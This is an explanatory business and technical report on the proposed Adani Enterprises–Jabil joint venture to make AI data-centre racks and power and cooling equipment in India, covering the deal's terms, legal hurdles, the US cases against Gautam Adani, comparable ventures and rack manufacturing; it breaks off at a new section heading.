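# The Adani–Jabil plan to manufacture AI data centre equipment in India

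## What Adani and Jabil announced

On 13 October 2026, the Indian company Adani Enterprises and the American electronics manufacturer Jabil signed a memorandum of understanding for a joint venture in India. The venture would run factories that make cabinets of AI computers for data centres, and the machinery that powers and cools those computers. Each company would own half. The memorandum is non-binding, so neither company is obliged to form the venture, and they had signed no binding contract when they announced it.

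The venture between Adani and Jabil would make hardware to go inside data centres, whoever owns them. Adani also plans to build data centres, but under a separate $100 billion programme. The headlines make the two easy to confuse. IANS's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil plan to build mega AI, data centre infra platform* (2026) could suggest new data centres, and the companies had used much the same phrase four months earlier in the press release that first made the idea public, Adani Group and Jabil's *Adani Enterprises and Jabil Target a Strategic Alliance*. Progress on the two should be judged separately, because a data centre developer needs land, a grid connection and tenants, while an equipment factory needs orders, parts, and people who can build complicated machines with very few defects.

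### What the factories would make

A data centre is a building full of computers, called servers, that store information and run software for people elsewhere. Servers take requests over a network and send back results, and have no screen or keyboard of their own. Operators bolt the servers into racks, which are metal cabinets somewhat taller than a person, and stand the racks in long rows.

An AI rack is a cabinet of AI processors, networking, power and cooling that works as one computing unit, whereas an ordinary rack is little more than shelving with a power supply. The largest AI models are too big for a single processor, so engineers split the work across many processors, which exchange data faster when they sit close together. Packing them tightly concentrates a lot of heat in one cabinet, and air struggles to carry it away. The racks the companies specified in June use liquid cooling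 instead.

The plan also covers equipment outside the rack. Adani and Jabil said in June that they intended to make devices for both the "white space", the floor where the racks stand, and the "grey space", the rooms of electrical and cooling plant behind it. Their intended customers were hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centres, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft; colocation providers, which rent out space, power and cooling to firms that bring their own servers; and ordinary businesses with their own data centres.

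The industry measures data centres in gigawatts because the electricity supply usually limits how much equipment a site can run. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Floor area is a poor guide to computing power because one AI rack can draw as much electricity as a whole row of older ones, and processor counts go out of date with each new generation. Nearly all the power a site uses turns into heat that the cooling plant must remove.

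According to Evertiq's *Jabil and Adani plan 50:50 joint venture for AI hardware in India* (2026), the companies expect the venture's rack manufacturing capacity to support computing systems with a combined power capacity of several gigawatts. The figure therefore refers to the power the racks would use in data centres, not the electricity the factory uses. The number of racks per gigawatt depends on how much power each rack draws. At 100 kilowatts each, a gigawatt is 10,000 racks; at 200 kilowatts, it is 5,000. A factory could double its capacity in gigawatts without making more racks if each rack drew twice as much power.

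More importantly, the companies gave no period for the "multi-GW" figure in June, and the published accounts of the October version do not include one either. Factory capacity is normally stated as an annual rate. Several gigawatts a year would be a very large operation for India, where the forecasts the companies cite put total data centre capacity at 5 to 8 gigawatts by 2030, but the same output spread over a decade would be much more modest. Until the companies give a period, the number is best read as a statement of ambition.

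### The two companies

Adani Enterprises is the listed flagship of the Adani Group, a conglomerate based in Ahmedabad in western India, whose businesses include energy, ports, logistics, real estate and defence. Gautam Adani chairs the group. In the stock exchange filing that carried the June release, Adani Enterprises (2026) said it builds new infrastructure businesses and later divests them into separately listed companies, such as Adani Ports, Adani Power and Adani Green Energy. The businesses it is now developing include airports, data centres, roads, green hydrogen, copper and petrochemicals.

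A hardware venture would suit Adani's habit of starting new businesses, but the list does not include electronics manufacturing, so Jabil would have to supply that experience. Adani's flagship company made a net loss of 11.6 billion rupees in the quarter from April to June 2026, compared with a profit of 8.9 billion a year earlier, even though its revenue rose by half to about 329 billion rupees (some $3.4 billion), according to figures from the broker Geojit (2026).

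Jabil, based in St. Petersburg, Florida, is a contract manufacturer, which means it builds products that other companies design or sell. It makes components for Apple, and for AI customers it makes servers, networking gear and other hardware. Morningstar puts its workforce at 140,000, and the company says it has more than 100 sites worldwide. It has also bought two specialists whose products are relevant to the Indian plan, Hanley Energy Group in power management and Mikros Technologies in liquid cooling.

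The AI boom has helped raise Jabil's revenue, which reached about $36 billion in fiscal 2026, the year ending 31 August, up from $29.8 billion the year before. The company forecasts $44.5 billion for fiscal 2027, above the average analyst estimate of $42.79 billion reported in Reuters' *Jabil forecasts full-year results above estimates on AI data center demand*. On a June call with analysts, transcribed in LSEG's *Q3 2026 Jabil Inc Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Mike Dastoor said he expected AI-related revenue of about $13.6 billion for fiscal 2026, up from $9 billion a year earlier. Dastoor also said that Jabil had almost doubled its revenue in India over the past year, partly because of demand for networking equipment. Jabil would therefore still have a growing business in India if the venture failed.

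### Why each side wants it

Gautam Adani presents the venture as an extension of the group's existing business of generating power and running data centres. He said in October that the aim was to move "from powering and hosting AI infrastructure to engineering and manufacturing" the systems inside data centres, IANS reported. In June he emphasised national goals more, speaking of assembling India's complete set of AI infrastructure, from green electricity to finished hardware, and of making the country an exporter of "intelligence" as well as a consumer.

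Jabil's chief executive, Dastoor, gave more commercial reasons. In June he praised India's skilled workforce and business environment. On the analysts' call two days after the June release, he added the size of the population and the government's push to turn India into a manufacturing hub. He described the offer to customers as a one-stop shop, combining Adani's strength in infrastructure and power with manufacturing expertise that Jabil had already proved in the United States. In the October statement, he said he hoped to "bring our rack-level data centre solutions to more hyperscalers", in India and elsewhere.

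These motives are compatible but different. A factory that mostly supplied Adani's own data centres would achieve much of what Gautam Adani describes, but it would do much less for Dastoor, who wants more hyperscale customers. Neither has explained what an energy and infrastructure group would contribute to an electronics factory, beyond general references to the group's capabilities. It could most obviously provide land, logistics, reliable electricity and orders from its data centres, and the orders would probably be worth the most.

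### From the June statement to the October memorandum

In their first public announcement, on 15 June 2026, the companies declared an "intent to form a strategic alliance". Adani Enterprises sent the release to India's two main stock exchanges the same day. *Adani and Jabil plan to make AI data-centre gear in India* (Constantin, 2026) noted at the time that this was an intent and that the companies gave no figure for it. The October memorandum covers many of the same points, and the table compares the two. The October column draws on the accounts by Evertiq, IANS and Geojit, and on a Reuters report that VCCircle published as *Apple supplier Jabil, Adani sign pact for AI data centre equipment venture* (2026).

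| Point | 15 June 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Press release announcing an intent | Signed memorandum, non-binding |
| Adani party | Adani Enterprises in the headline, Adani Group in the text | Adani Enterprises |
| Form | "Strategic alliance", with no ownership split | Joint venture, owned 50:50 |
| Computing products | Liquid-cooled AI racks, servers, storage, networking | AI racks, servers, storage, networking |
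| Power and cooling products | Power distribution units, coolant distribution units, transformers, switchgear, bus bars, thermal management systems | Equipment including power distribution units, liquid cooling systems and transformers |
| Work at the customer's site | "Design-to-deployment", without detail | Installation and commissioning |
| Capacity | "Multi-GW" of rack manufacturing | Racks for several gigawatts of computing |
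| Markets | India and abroad, with heavy stress on exports | Indian demand, with support for exports |
| Conditions | Warning that the parties might fail to agree a binding contract | Definitive agreements, approvals and customary conditions |

The ownership split is the most substantial addition. In June the companies did not specify what form their "strategic alliance" would take, and the term can cover anything from a supply contract to a merger of operations. Dastoor said on that month's call that there was no definitive framework yet and declined to comment on "financials or structure". By October the two sides had settled the outline of the structure, at least on paper, with each to own half of a separate company. They had still published nothing on the financials.

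The October announcement also made clear that the Indian partner is Adani Enterprises, since the memorandum is with that company. The June release had named Adani Enterprises in its headline, but its text named the wider Adani Group as the party making the announcement. The distinction matters because Adani Enterprises is a listed company with its own accounts and outside shareholders, and it would pay for half a factory.

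The other new item was installation and commissioning, which means placing and connecting the equipment at the customer's site, then testing it there under power and with coolant running before the customer relies on it. Naming this work is a firmer claim than the June phrase "design-to-deployment", which arguably already implied it, because the venture would have to keep engineers at customers' sites as well as workers in a factory, and take responsibility for faults that appear only when everything runs together.

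Some of the other differences probably mean less than they seem to. The June list includes switchgear (the switches and breakers that control and protect electrical circuits) and bus bars (solid metal conductors for heavy currents), which the October accounts don't mention. But Evertiq and VCCircle both introduce their October lists of power and cooling equipment with the word "including", so the omission isn't evidence that the companies dropped anything. The change of tone on exports is also hard to interpret. In June the companies wrote of India as "a premier hub for AI hardware export" and promised thousands of skilled engineering jobs. In October, IANS reported that the venture would serve domestic demand and support exports. The change could reflect a more cautious view of foreign sales, but it could just as well reflect a different drafter or the plainer style that suits a signed document.

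Geojit and other outlets describe a venture to "manufacture and assemble" equipment; in June the companies wrote of "manufacturing and integration". Both phrases could describe a factory that puts together parts made elsewhere, which is normal in AI hardware. They also leave open how much of each rack would be made in India. A plant that makes its own circuit boards and metalwork could fairly be called an AI rack factory, but so could one that bolts imported servers into imported cabinets.

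The two announcements were nearly equally conditional. In June, the companies listed, among other risks, that they might not negotiate and sign a binding agreement. In October, they made the venture subject to definitive agreements (the binding contracts that would create it), approvals, and customary conditions. The published accounts do not identify the approvals. Four months of talks had evidently produced some agreement, but either company could still withdraw.

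### What the companies have not disclosed

Reuters reported in June that the companies had disclosed no financial details of the joint venture, and reports of the October release give no investment figure either. The large dollar figures in the two announcements describe the wider market and other spending. The companies estimate the worldwide market at more than $3 trillion over seven years. The $100 billion is for Adani's data centre programme, and the figure of more than $50 billion given in June is planned spending by hyperscalers in India. As equal owners, the two companies would ordinarily contribute equal capital, but the ownership split doesn't indicate the total investment or the size of the factory.

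Adani and Jabil have not named a site or a state. Jabil had already signed a non-binding memorandum with the government of Tamil Nadu in September 2024 and a later one with the government of Gujarat, Adani's home state. Jabil said the Gujarat memorandum would let it explore expansion there. These agreements make both states plausible locations, but neither the June release nor the October reports connect the venture to either.

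There is no start date for construction or production. The closest indication is Dastoor's remark in June that fiscal 2028, which for Jabil begins in September 2027, was the more realistic starting point for meaningful contributions. If that still holds, Jabil's forecast of $44.5 billion for fiscal 2027 includes little or nothing from the venture. Dastoor's next scheduled opportunity to update the estimate is 16 December 2026, when Jabil reports its next quarterly results, according to FN2's *Jabil Inc. earnings overview*.

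The companies have not named a customer. Jabil won its third hyperscale client in the spring of 2026, but on the June call Dastoor did not identify the client or say that it would buy equipment made in India. Adani's data centres look like a natural first buyer, but the companies have announced no order from them. They have not named a chip supplier either. The product lists in both announcements range from racks to transformers but do not include AI processors, so the venture or its customers would have to get those from another company.

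Another Adani deal suggests what a firmer announcement might include. In the second half of 2026, Adani Airport Holdings, a subsidiary of Adani Enterprises, signed binding agreements to sell new shares to outside investors. Geojit reported the sum (98.25 billion rupees, or about $1 billion), the investors' names, the combined stake they would receive (about 5.54%), and a schedule of three payments ending by July 2027. A manufacturing venture has more to keep confidential than a share sale, particularly its prices and its customers' names. But a binding contract with Jabil would have to specify at least the capital and each side's duties, and the companies have so far made neither public.

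## Turning the memorandum into a binding joint venture

Adani and Jabil have said since June that they are working on the binding contracts. India Gazette's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil target a strategic alliance* quoted that month's release, which said the companies were "currently working on the definitive operational frameworks and formal documentation". Four months later they signed a memorandum instead, and on 21 October Insider Monkey's *Jabil (JBL) Guides to 24% Growth* still called the deal only a framework. The October signature is therefore weak evidence that the final contracts are close, though this pace is not unusual for two large companies planning a factory together.

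### From due diligence to the first capital

The work normally starts with due diligence, in which each company's lawyers, accountants and engineers investigate the other company and whatever it would contribute. A new venture has no accounts to study, so the partners mostly have to examine each other. Jabil would check Adani's title to any land it offers, the reliability of its power supply, and its record on bribery and sanctions. Adani would check Jabil's costs, defect rates and existing commitments to other customers. If Jabil contributed part of its existing Indian operations, Adani would also have to check those factories' contracts, taxes and staff, and some of their customers would probably have to consent to the transfer.

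The partners then negotiate a joint venture agreement and a shareholders' agreement, which lawyers often combine. The joint venture agreement fixes what the company will do, how much each side must invest, and which conditions they must meet first. It usually includes a long-stop date, after which either side may withdraw if the conditions have not been met. Once the company exists, the shareholders' agreement governs who appoints the directors and managers, which decisions need both owners' approval, and how an owner can sell its shares. In India the partners would also copy the main terms into the company's articles of association, its internal rulebook. The Supreme Court of India held in *V. B. Rangaraj v. V. B. Gopalakrishnan* that a private agreement restricting share transfers did not bind the company or its shareholders unless the articles contained the restriction.

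The clause defining the venture's scope may be the hardest to settle, because Jabil already makes networking equipment in India and is expanding there. Jabil keeps all the profit on an order it fills in its own factory but would keep only half on one it passed to the venture. Without an exclusivity clause, it could pass on only the orders it didn't want. Adani therefore has reason to ask for exclusivity, at least for AI racks, though Jabil will have reason to keep any such commitment narrow.

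Jabil would also have to license its designs and processes to the new company. The customer often owns the design of what a contract manufacturer builds. On the June earnings call, chief executive Mike Dastoor praised Jabil's model for avoiding "the product ownership and IP risk" that comes with selling one's own products, according to LSEG's transcript. For racks, the licence would therefore mainly cover know-how, such as assembly methods, test procedures and factory software, and each customer would have to approve the use of its design in India. Power and cooling equipment is different because Hanley and Mikros, the specialists Jabil bought, have their own products. The licence would have to specify whether the venture pays a royalty and who owns the improvements its engineers make. It would also have to specify whether the venture can keep using the know-how if Jabil sells its half, because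 Adani's stake in the venture would be worth far less if the licence ended then.

The partners would also need to agree on contracts between the venture and its parents. Adani might sell it land, electricity and logistics and buy its racks. Jabil might sell it components, management services and the time of experienced staff. Each parent would then be on both sides of a deal and could gain by tilting the price in its own favour. If the venture cut the price of a rack by $100 for a data centre that Adani Enterprises wholly owned, then, ignoring tax, Adani would save $100 as the buyer and lose $50 as half-owner of the seller, while Jabil would lose $50. The temptation would nearly disappear if the buyer were AdaniConneX, the data centre company that Adani Enterprises half owns, because Adani's share of the saving would also be $50. Jabil would be similarly tempted to overcharge the venture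 for parts. Partners usually deal with this by requiring market prices and barring the interested parent from voting on its own contracts.

Under Indian listing rules, a joint venture counts as a related party of Adani Enterprises, so the audit committee of Adani's board would have to approve dealings between the two companies in advance. The largest dealings would also need a shareholder vote in which related shareholders could not vote in favour. These rules protect Adani's outside shareholders more than they protect Jabil.

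Once the partners have met the conditions, they subscribe for shares and the venture receives its first money. They may pay in stages, for example when the venture acquires a site, orders machinery or wins a customer. The first payment may therefore be much smaller than the headline commitment, but it is the better guide to how far the partners have progressed.

### What Indian law requires

Foreign investment rules should not be much of an obstacle. India allows foreigners to own up to 100% of a manufacturing company under the automatic route, which needs no prior government approval, and the policy expressly includes contract manufacturing. Jabil could legally own the whole factory, so the equal split is a commercial choice.

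The automatic route still has conditions. The company must issue shares within 60 days of receiving the foreign investor's money and report this to the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, within 30 days of issuing them. It may not sell shares to a foreign investor below fair value. Since 2020 India has also required government approval for many investments from countries that share a land border with it, a rule aimed chiefly at China. Jabil is American, so the rule should not affect its half, but it could matter if the partners later wanted a Chinese component maker as a shareholder.

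Whether the partners must notify the Competition Commission of India depends on what they put into the venture. The Competition Act requires parties to notify the commission of an acquisition, merger or amalgamation if, among other tests, their combined Indian assets exceed 25 billion rupees (about $260 million) or their combined Indian turnover exceeds 75 billion rupees. Adani Enterprises is far above both figures. But lawyers generally treat a greenfield venture, one that the partners build from nothing, as outside the merger rules, because nobody is acquiring an existing business. A separate exemption covers targets with Indian assets of no more than 4.5 billion rupees or turnover of no more than 12.5 billion.

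Moving an existing Jabil plant or business into the venture could change that answer. Since September 2024, the Act has also required clearance for transactions worth more than 20 billion rupees (about $207 million) if the target has substantial operations in India, even when the target would otherwise be small enough for the exemption. When a filing is necessary, the parties may not close the deal until the Commission clears it. The Commission has 30 days to form a first opinion and 150 days for the whole review. It can fine companies that close early up to 1% of turnover, assets or deal value, whichever is highest.

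Exclusivity and non-compete clauses raise a different competition issue, because an agreement not to compete may break the Act's rules on cartels. The Act exempts joint ventures that increase efficiency, and Jabil and Adani hardly compete today, so this is likely to affect the drafting more than the outcome. Under the merger rules alone, a new factory with fresh capital might not need clearance, so there would be reason for some scepticism if the companies blamed a delay on regulators without saying which one.

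### Equal ownership and deadlock

With each partner holding half the shares, neither can pass even an ordinary shareholder resolution alone. If they also appoint equal numbers of directors, as equal owners usually do, neither can control the board. This would give Adani a veto over a business in which Jabil has almost all the technical knowledge, and Jabil a veto over a company in Adani's home market, where Adani might supply the land and power and buy some of the output. An equal split also avoids an early argument over whose contribution is worth more, which is hard to settle while the factory has no site, budget or customer.

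Under American accounting rules, a company normally reports its share of a jointly controlled venture's profit instead of adding the venture's sales to its own revenue. If Jabil owned half of a venture that sold $1 billion of racks and kept 4% after tax, it would record $20 million of profit and no revenue, apart from anything it sold to the venture itself. Investors who expect multi-gigawatt capacity to raise Jabil's sales by billions could be disappointed even if the factory did well. The venture's spending on buildings and machines would also stay out of Jabil's own capital expenditure, although Jabil would still have to contribute cash.

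Equal ownership risks deadlock, because neither owner can outvote the other when they disagree. This could easily happen here. Adani might want to build a large factory early, to supply its data centres and meet national goals, while Jabil might prefer to wait for firm orders. On the June call, Dastoor said Jabil was expanding capacity "in a disciplined way tied to visible customer demand". They could also disagree over a second funding round, or over whether scarce racks should go to an Adani data centre or an outside hyperscaler.

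A casting vote is the simplest remedy for deadlock. The model articles in India's Companies Act give the chairperson of the board a second vote in a tie, unless the company adopts a different rule. This would let the partner that appointed the chairperson decide tied votes, so equal partners commonly remove the provision or rotate the chair. Alternatively, the managers, probably from Jabil, could run the factory within an agreed budget, and only a list of reserved matters, such as new debt, large investments, contracts with a parent or a change of business, would need both owners' consent. A longer list gives the owners more protection but creates more opportunities for deadlock. To limit the disruption, agreements often carry the previous year's budget forward while the two chief executives try to settle the dispute, and send technical or accounting questions to an independent expert.

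Buy-out clauses are for disputes that the partners can't resolve. In one common version, one owner names a price per share and the other must either buy or sell at that price, which discourages an unfair offer. Indian currency rules complicate this, because an Indian resident generally may not pay a foreign seller more than fair value, and a foreign buyer may not pay an Indian seller less. The rules also prevent a foreign investor from using an option to sell to guarantee a return. Jabil could therefore negotiate a right to sell its half to Adani, but not at a fixed price that protected it against loss.

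A buyout would probably be harder in practice than in law. Adani would own a factory without the company that knew how to run it, while Jabil, if it were the buyer, might depend on its former partner for power, land and orders. A sound exit clause would keep the licence and main supply contracts in force for some years after a sale. AdaniConneX shows that Adani Enterprises can work within an equal partnership, but a data centre company signs long leases and faces fewer urgent decisions than a factory whose products change with each generation of chips.

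### Jabil's stated timetable

On the 17 June call, Dastoor was enthusiastic about the venture but careful about its status. In his prepared remarks he called it a longer-term opportunity, and he told a Bank of America analyst that "this is an FY28 event". He said building the capacity would be "the main gating factor". Another analyst asked how a capital-intensive project could fit Jabil's policy of spending little on plant, and whether the company was considering a joint venture or funding by its partner. Dastoor replied that "we haven't figured out structure and capital and all that".

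He added that he was still comfortable with Jabil's normal capital expenditure of 1.5% to 2% of revenue, because making racks in India would resemble what Jabil already does, on a larger scale. Jabil forecasts revenue of $44.5 billion for fiscal 2027, so that range would be about $670 million to $890 million for all its factories worldwide. The venture would disrupt Jabil's other expansion plans unless it were fairly cheap for its size or relied heavily on money from Adani, customers or lenders.

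When discussing spare land beside Jabil's North Carolina site, Dastoor said the company was looking at existing buildings as an alternative to "another 12, 18 months of build-out". If a new factory in India took as long, the partners would have had to start work between March and September 2026 to open it at the start of fiscal 2028, and both dates had passed when they signed the memorandum. To open it by the end of that fiscal year, in August 2028, they would have to sign binding agreements and then start work between about March and August 2027. New production lines also need months to reach full output. The fiscal 2028 target is still possible, but for a new building it implies contracts in the first half of 2027 and a modest contribution late in the fiscal year. An existing building would give the partners more time.

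The venture seems to have received less attention on the call of 30 September, two weeks before the memorandum. StockStory's *JBL Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) summarised managers' remarks on AI demand, margins and supply shortages without mentioning Adani, though a short investor summary may have left the subject out. Management also said that new capacity in Mexico, India and Southeast Asia had come online ahead of schedule, which is an encouraging sign of Jabil's ability to build in India.

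### The American cases against Gautam Adani

Jabil's due diligence has to cover the US criminal case against Gautam Adani. In November 2024 prosecutors charged him over an alleged scheme to bribe Indian officials to secure approval for a solar project, and accused him of misleading American investors about his company's anti-corruption practices. Reuters' *Adani criminal case in US* (2026) reports that Nicholas Garaufis, a federal judge in Brooklyn, dismissed the criminal charges on 10 August 2026 at the Justice Department's request. According to The New Indian Express' *US judge drops all criminal charges against billionaire Gautam Adani* (2026), the dismissal was with prejudice, which means prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again.

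Thyagarajan, in *US court accepts Trump government proposal to dismisses fraud charges*, listed the dismissed counts as securities fraud, conspiracy to commit securities fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The order also dismissed those counts against Adani's nephew Sagar Adani and another executive, Vneet Jaain. The judge did not dismiss the remaining charges against five other defendants, who are all charged with conspiring to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Four of them also face an obstruction count. CBS News' *Judge grants DOJ's request to dismiss charges against billionaire Adani* described this as a refusal, while Thyagarajan reported that the judge had reserved his decision because the Justice Department had not adequately supported its request. Gautam Adani was never charged with either offence, so the open counts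 do not threaten him directly, but they could still bring evidence about the alleged scheme into court.

Garaufis was unusually critical of how the department reached its decision. A senior official, Trent McCotter, had worked with Adani's defence lawyers without input from the prosecutors and agents who investigated the case. The judge called the irregularities "concerning". McCotter said the case was primarily foreign, hard to prove and out of line with the department's priorities. The judge also examined Adani's November 2024 promise to invest $10 billion in the United States, which Adani's lawyers had raised with the department as a possible part of a resolution. He said he was satisfied that the pledge had not influenced the decision. He also said his ruling expressed no opinion on the merits of the case.

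Reuters reported that Gautam Adani agreed to pay $6 million and Sagar Adani $12 million to resolve civil charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Separately, Adani Enterprises agreed to pay the US Treasury $275 million to settle alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. The Adani Group has consistently denied wrongdoing in the bribery case, and Gautam Adani welcomed the dismissal "with humility and deep respect for the judicial process".

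For Jabil, the dismissal removes the most obvious obstacle. A criminal case against a partner's chairman can worry banks, insurers and large customers, and a conviction could have disrupted the venture after Jabil had invested. Jabil still announced the alliance in June, while the charges were pending, so the case evidently did not rule out a partnership. The judge refused to endorse the decision to dismiss the case, so Jabil has to assess the underlying conduct itself.

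The Iran settlement may matter more to the contract because it concerns Adani Enterprises itself, which would own the other half of the venture. American sanctions rules treat a foreign company as owned or controlled by a US person if that person holds 50% or more of it. Jabil's half share would meet that threshold, so the venture would itself have to obey the American ban on dealings with Iran, and Jabil could face civil penalties if the venture did not. Bribery law requires a US-listed company with half or less of the votes in a venture to use its influence in good faith to make the venture keep proper accounts and controls, and places a stricter duty on a majority owner. Jabil will probably ask for audit rights, the right to choose the finance or compliance chief, and a right to leave if Adani breaches these rules. Adani might find such terms intrusive, but an American partner would ordinarily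 ask for them, and Adani could accept them more easily now than during a prosecution.

### What became of five earlier plans

Several comparable plans show where a venture like this can succeed or stop. Each involves an Indian conglomerate with a foreign technology partner, an earlier Adani venture, or an earlier Jabil memorandum in India.

| Plan | First public step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
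| Vedanta and Foxconn, chips | Memorandum, February 2022; agreement with Gujarat for a $19.5 billion project, September 2022 | Foxconn withdrew in July 2023; the partners built no factory |
| Adani and Tower Semiconductor, chips | Maharashtra approved a plan of about $10 billion, September 2024 | Adani had paused the talks by spring 2025 |
| Reliance and Sanmina, electronics | Agreement for a 50.1% Reliance stake, March 2022 | The deal closed in October 2022 and the venture operates in Chennai |
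| Adani Enterprises and EdgeConneX, data centres | Agreement for a 50:50 venture, AdaniConneX, February 2021 | First data centre opened in Chennai in late 2022; the company has continued to expand |
| Jabil and the state of Gujarat, electronics | Memorandum, November 2024 | Jabil announced a factory in March 2025 |

Vedanta, an Indian mining and metals group, and Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, had money and official backing for their chip venture, but neither had its own technology for making chips at scale. Their talks to bring in the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics stalled. Jabil is in a better position, since it already builds AI racks in the United States. Registering a joint company is also weak evidence that a venture will go ahead. Vedanta and Foxconn had registered one, and Foxconn had to ask for its name to be removed from it after withdrawing.

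Adani's talks with Tower, an Israeli chipmaker, are the more worrying precedent. Maharashtra had approved the project, but Reuters reported that Adani stopped the talks after an internal review found the commercial case too weak. Adani doubted both the demand and how much Tower would contribute. It could reach the same conclusion about a rack factory if Jabil offered mostly know-how and no hyperscaler committed to buy. However, an AI rack factory should cost much less than a chip plant, and Adani's own data centres will need racks, which gives the group a reason to continue that it didn't have with Tower.

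The Reliance–Sanmina joint venture is the closest match. Sanmina is an American contract manufacturer like Jabil, and the partners intended to make equipment for data centres and communications networks, among other products. But Reliance bought new shares in Sanmina's existing Indian company, which already had a factory, staff and customers, and Sanmina's managers continued to run it. Reliance's 50.1% stake also avoided an equal split of ownership. If Adani and Jabil want a quick start, contributing one of Jabil's Indian plants would be the obvious way to copy this, though it would complicate the negotiation and might require a competition filing.

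Jabil's agreement with Gujarat is the only memorandum in the group that led to a firmer commitment, which took about four months. This suggests that Jabil is serious about India. But the decision was simpler because Jabil did not have to agree with an equal partner about capital, control and prices, and the factory it announced is not yet in production.

Both ventures that reached operation, Reliance–Sanmina and AdaniConneX, became public only after the partners had agreed to form them. The two chip plans became public earlier and failed before the partners had committed the main capital. Companies that wait for a signed contract can abandon failed talks without anyone noticing, so this contrast partly reflects when each pair chose to announce and does not establish that early announcements are a bad sign. The five cases were also chosen because they are well known or similar to this plan,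 so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

### Signs that the contract is done or stalling

The clearest sign of a binding deal would be an Adani Enterprises filing to the Indian stock exchanges saying that the partners have signed a joint venture or shareholders' agreement. India's disclosure rules require companies to report a material agreement within a day, including the parties, the purpose and significant terms such as rights to appoint directors. Jabil would have to report a material agreement outside its ordinary business to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. However, Jabil is large enough that it might consider the venture immaterial, so the absence of a Jabil filing would be weaker evidence that no agreement had been signed than the absence of an Adani filing.

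After that, the capital the partners commit matters more than the paperwork. India's company registry shows paid-up capital, which is the money shareholders have put in. A new company with a token sum would show only that lawyers had set up a legal entity, as Vedanta and Foxconn's lawyers had. Adani and Jabil would find it much harder to withdraw once both had put in several billion rupees, named a chief executive and ordered machinery.

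Stalling would probably be less visible, since neither company has to announce that talks have slowed. Jabil's call on 16 December 2026 is an early test, but two months is a short time to finish these contracts, so a statement that talks are continuing would not be a warning sign. If Dastoor stopped mentioning fiscal 2028 or moved the date back, that would be stronger evidence of a delay. A second memorandum, for instance with a state government, would add little unless it came with capital. If Jabil expanded its wholly owned rack production in India for a hyperscaler, or Adani ordered large numbers of racks from another manufacturer, that would suggest the partners were drifting apart. If there are still no binding agreements by the middle of 2027, a newly built factory is unlikely to contribute much in fiscal 2028.

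## Building and testing an AI rack

If Adani and Jabil sign binding contracts, their factory will have to build AI racks with thousands of joints and connectors, and a single bad one can slow or stop the whole rack. A current example is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack from NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the world's AI processors. It combines 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the AI calculation, with 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs).

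When NVIDIA announced full production in 2026, it named 29 companies that were building the systems or supplying storage and software for them. Jabil was not on the list, but NVIDIA did not present the list as complete, and a contract manufacturer can work under another company's name. Racks with other companies' chips are built and tested in much the same way.

### The twelve integration levels

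Server makers describe how complete a product is on a scale from Level 1 (L1) to Level 12 (L12). The table combines definitions from two server makers, in AMAX's *Server Manufacturing Levels Defined* and Gigabyte's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, and matches them to the work on an AI rack.

| Level | Product at the end | Work on an AI rack |
|---|---|---|
| L1–L3 | Metal and plastic parts, then an empty chassis | Making the bodies of the trays |
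| L4–L5 | Chassis with power supply and cables, tested as an enclosure | Preparing a tray for its circuit board |
| L6 | Chassis with a main board that powers on | Fitting the finished board |
| L7–L9 | Server with cards, drives, processors and memory | Box build |
| L10 | Complete, tested server | Finished compute tray with its cooling parts |
| L11 | Complete, tested rack | Rack integration, leak test, power-on, software, full-load test |
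| L12 | Several racks tested as one cluster | Cluster test at the factory or the customer's site |

The scale has no level for mounting components on circuit boards, which has to happen before L6. It also suits ordinary servers better than AI servers, whose processors often arrive already attached to the board. Companies define the levels differently. AMAX counts some multi-rack testing as L11, while Gigabyte counts it as L12. If the venture announced an "L11 factory", a buyer would still need to know which tests it ran.

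### From circuit board to crate

Board production starts with a bare circuit board, a laminated sheet with many layers of copper wiring. A printer pushes solder paste through a stencil onto the points where components will sit. Machines place the components, often thousands of them, and an oven melts the paste to form solid joints. This process is called surface mount technology (SMT). Cameras then check the visible joints, and X-ray machines check those hidden under large chips. The board that carries Vera Rubin's processors is complex and very thick, according to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*. Thick boards are hard to heat evenly, so some joints may form badly and fail only later, under load.

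In the box build, technicians fix the board into a metal tray and add any missing parts, such as memory, drives and network adapters. A liquid-cooled tray also needs cold plates, metal blocks that sit on the chips and carry coolant through fine channels. Quick-disconnect couplings let technicians connect the tray to the rack's coolant pipes, or disconnect it, with almost no spillage. The tray then goes through start-up, firmware and network checks, and a burn-in test that runs it hard enough to expose parts likely to fail early.

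Rack integration begins with an empty cabinet. The research firm SemiAnalysis's parts list for a Vera Rubin rack gives an idea of the work. Technicians install power shelves, which convert the building's alternating current to direct current, and a bus bar, which carries the direct current down the rack. They add manifolds, the pipes that carry coolant to and from each tray, and the backplane, the high-speed wiring through which the GPUs exchange data. Then they slide in 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays that route data between the GPUs. As each tray goes in, its main power, data and coolant connectors join those at the back of the rack, where a bent pin or misaligned rail is hard to see.

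Before adding liquid, technicians fill the cooling loop with gas, close the valves and watch the pressure. A slow fall indicates a leak, and escaping gas does not damage the electronics. They then flush out debris such as metal shavings, which could block a cold plate, and fill the loop with coolant. At L11, Gigabyte checks flow rate, pressure, power, cooling capacity and the leak detection system.

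Technicians turn on the power in stages, starting with the shelves and the small controllers that monitor each tray. They load matching firmware onto every device, because mismatched versions can cause faults that look like broken hardware. They also install the software the customer wants. For the full-load test, they run all 72 GPUs at or near maximum power while the chips exchange data. Engineers watch temperatures, coolant flow and the error rate on every link. If a part fails, they replace it and repeat some or all of the test.

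Flex, a contract manufacturer that competes with Jabil, offers testing of single servers, racks and clusters of several racks. Adani and Jabil could run cluster tests at the customer's site as part of the installation and commissioning they announced in October, so their factory might not need the space and power for those tests.

Before shipping, workers drain and seal the cooling loop and bolt the rack, which weighs well over a tonne, to a cushioned pallet with sensors that record shocks and tilting. Receiving a complete rack saves customers a lot of work, but a rough journey can loosen connections that passed testing in the factory, so customers normally repeat part of the test on arrival.

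### Who builds the compute tray

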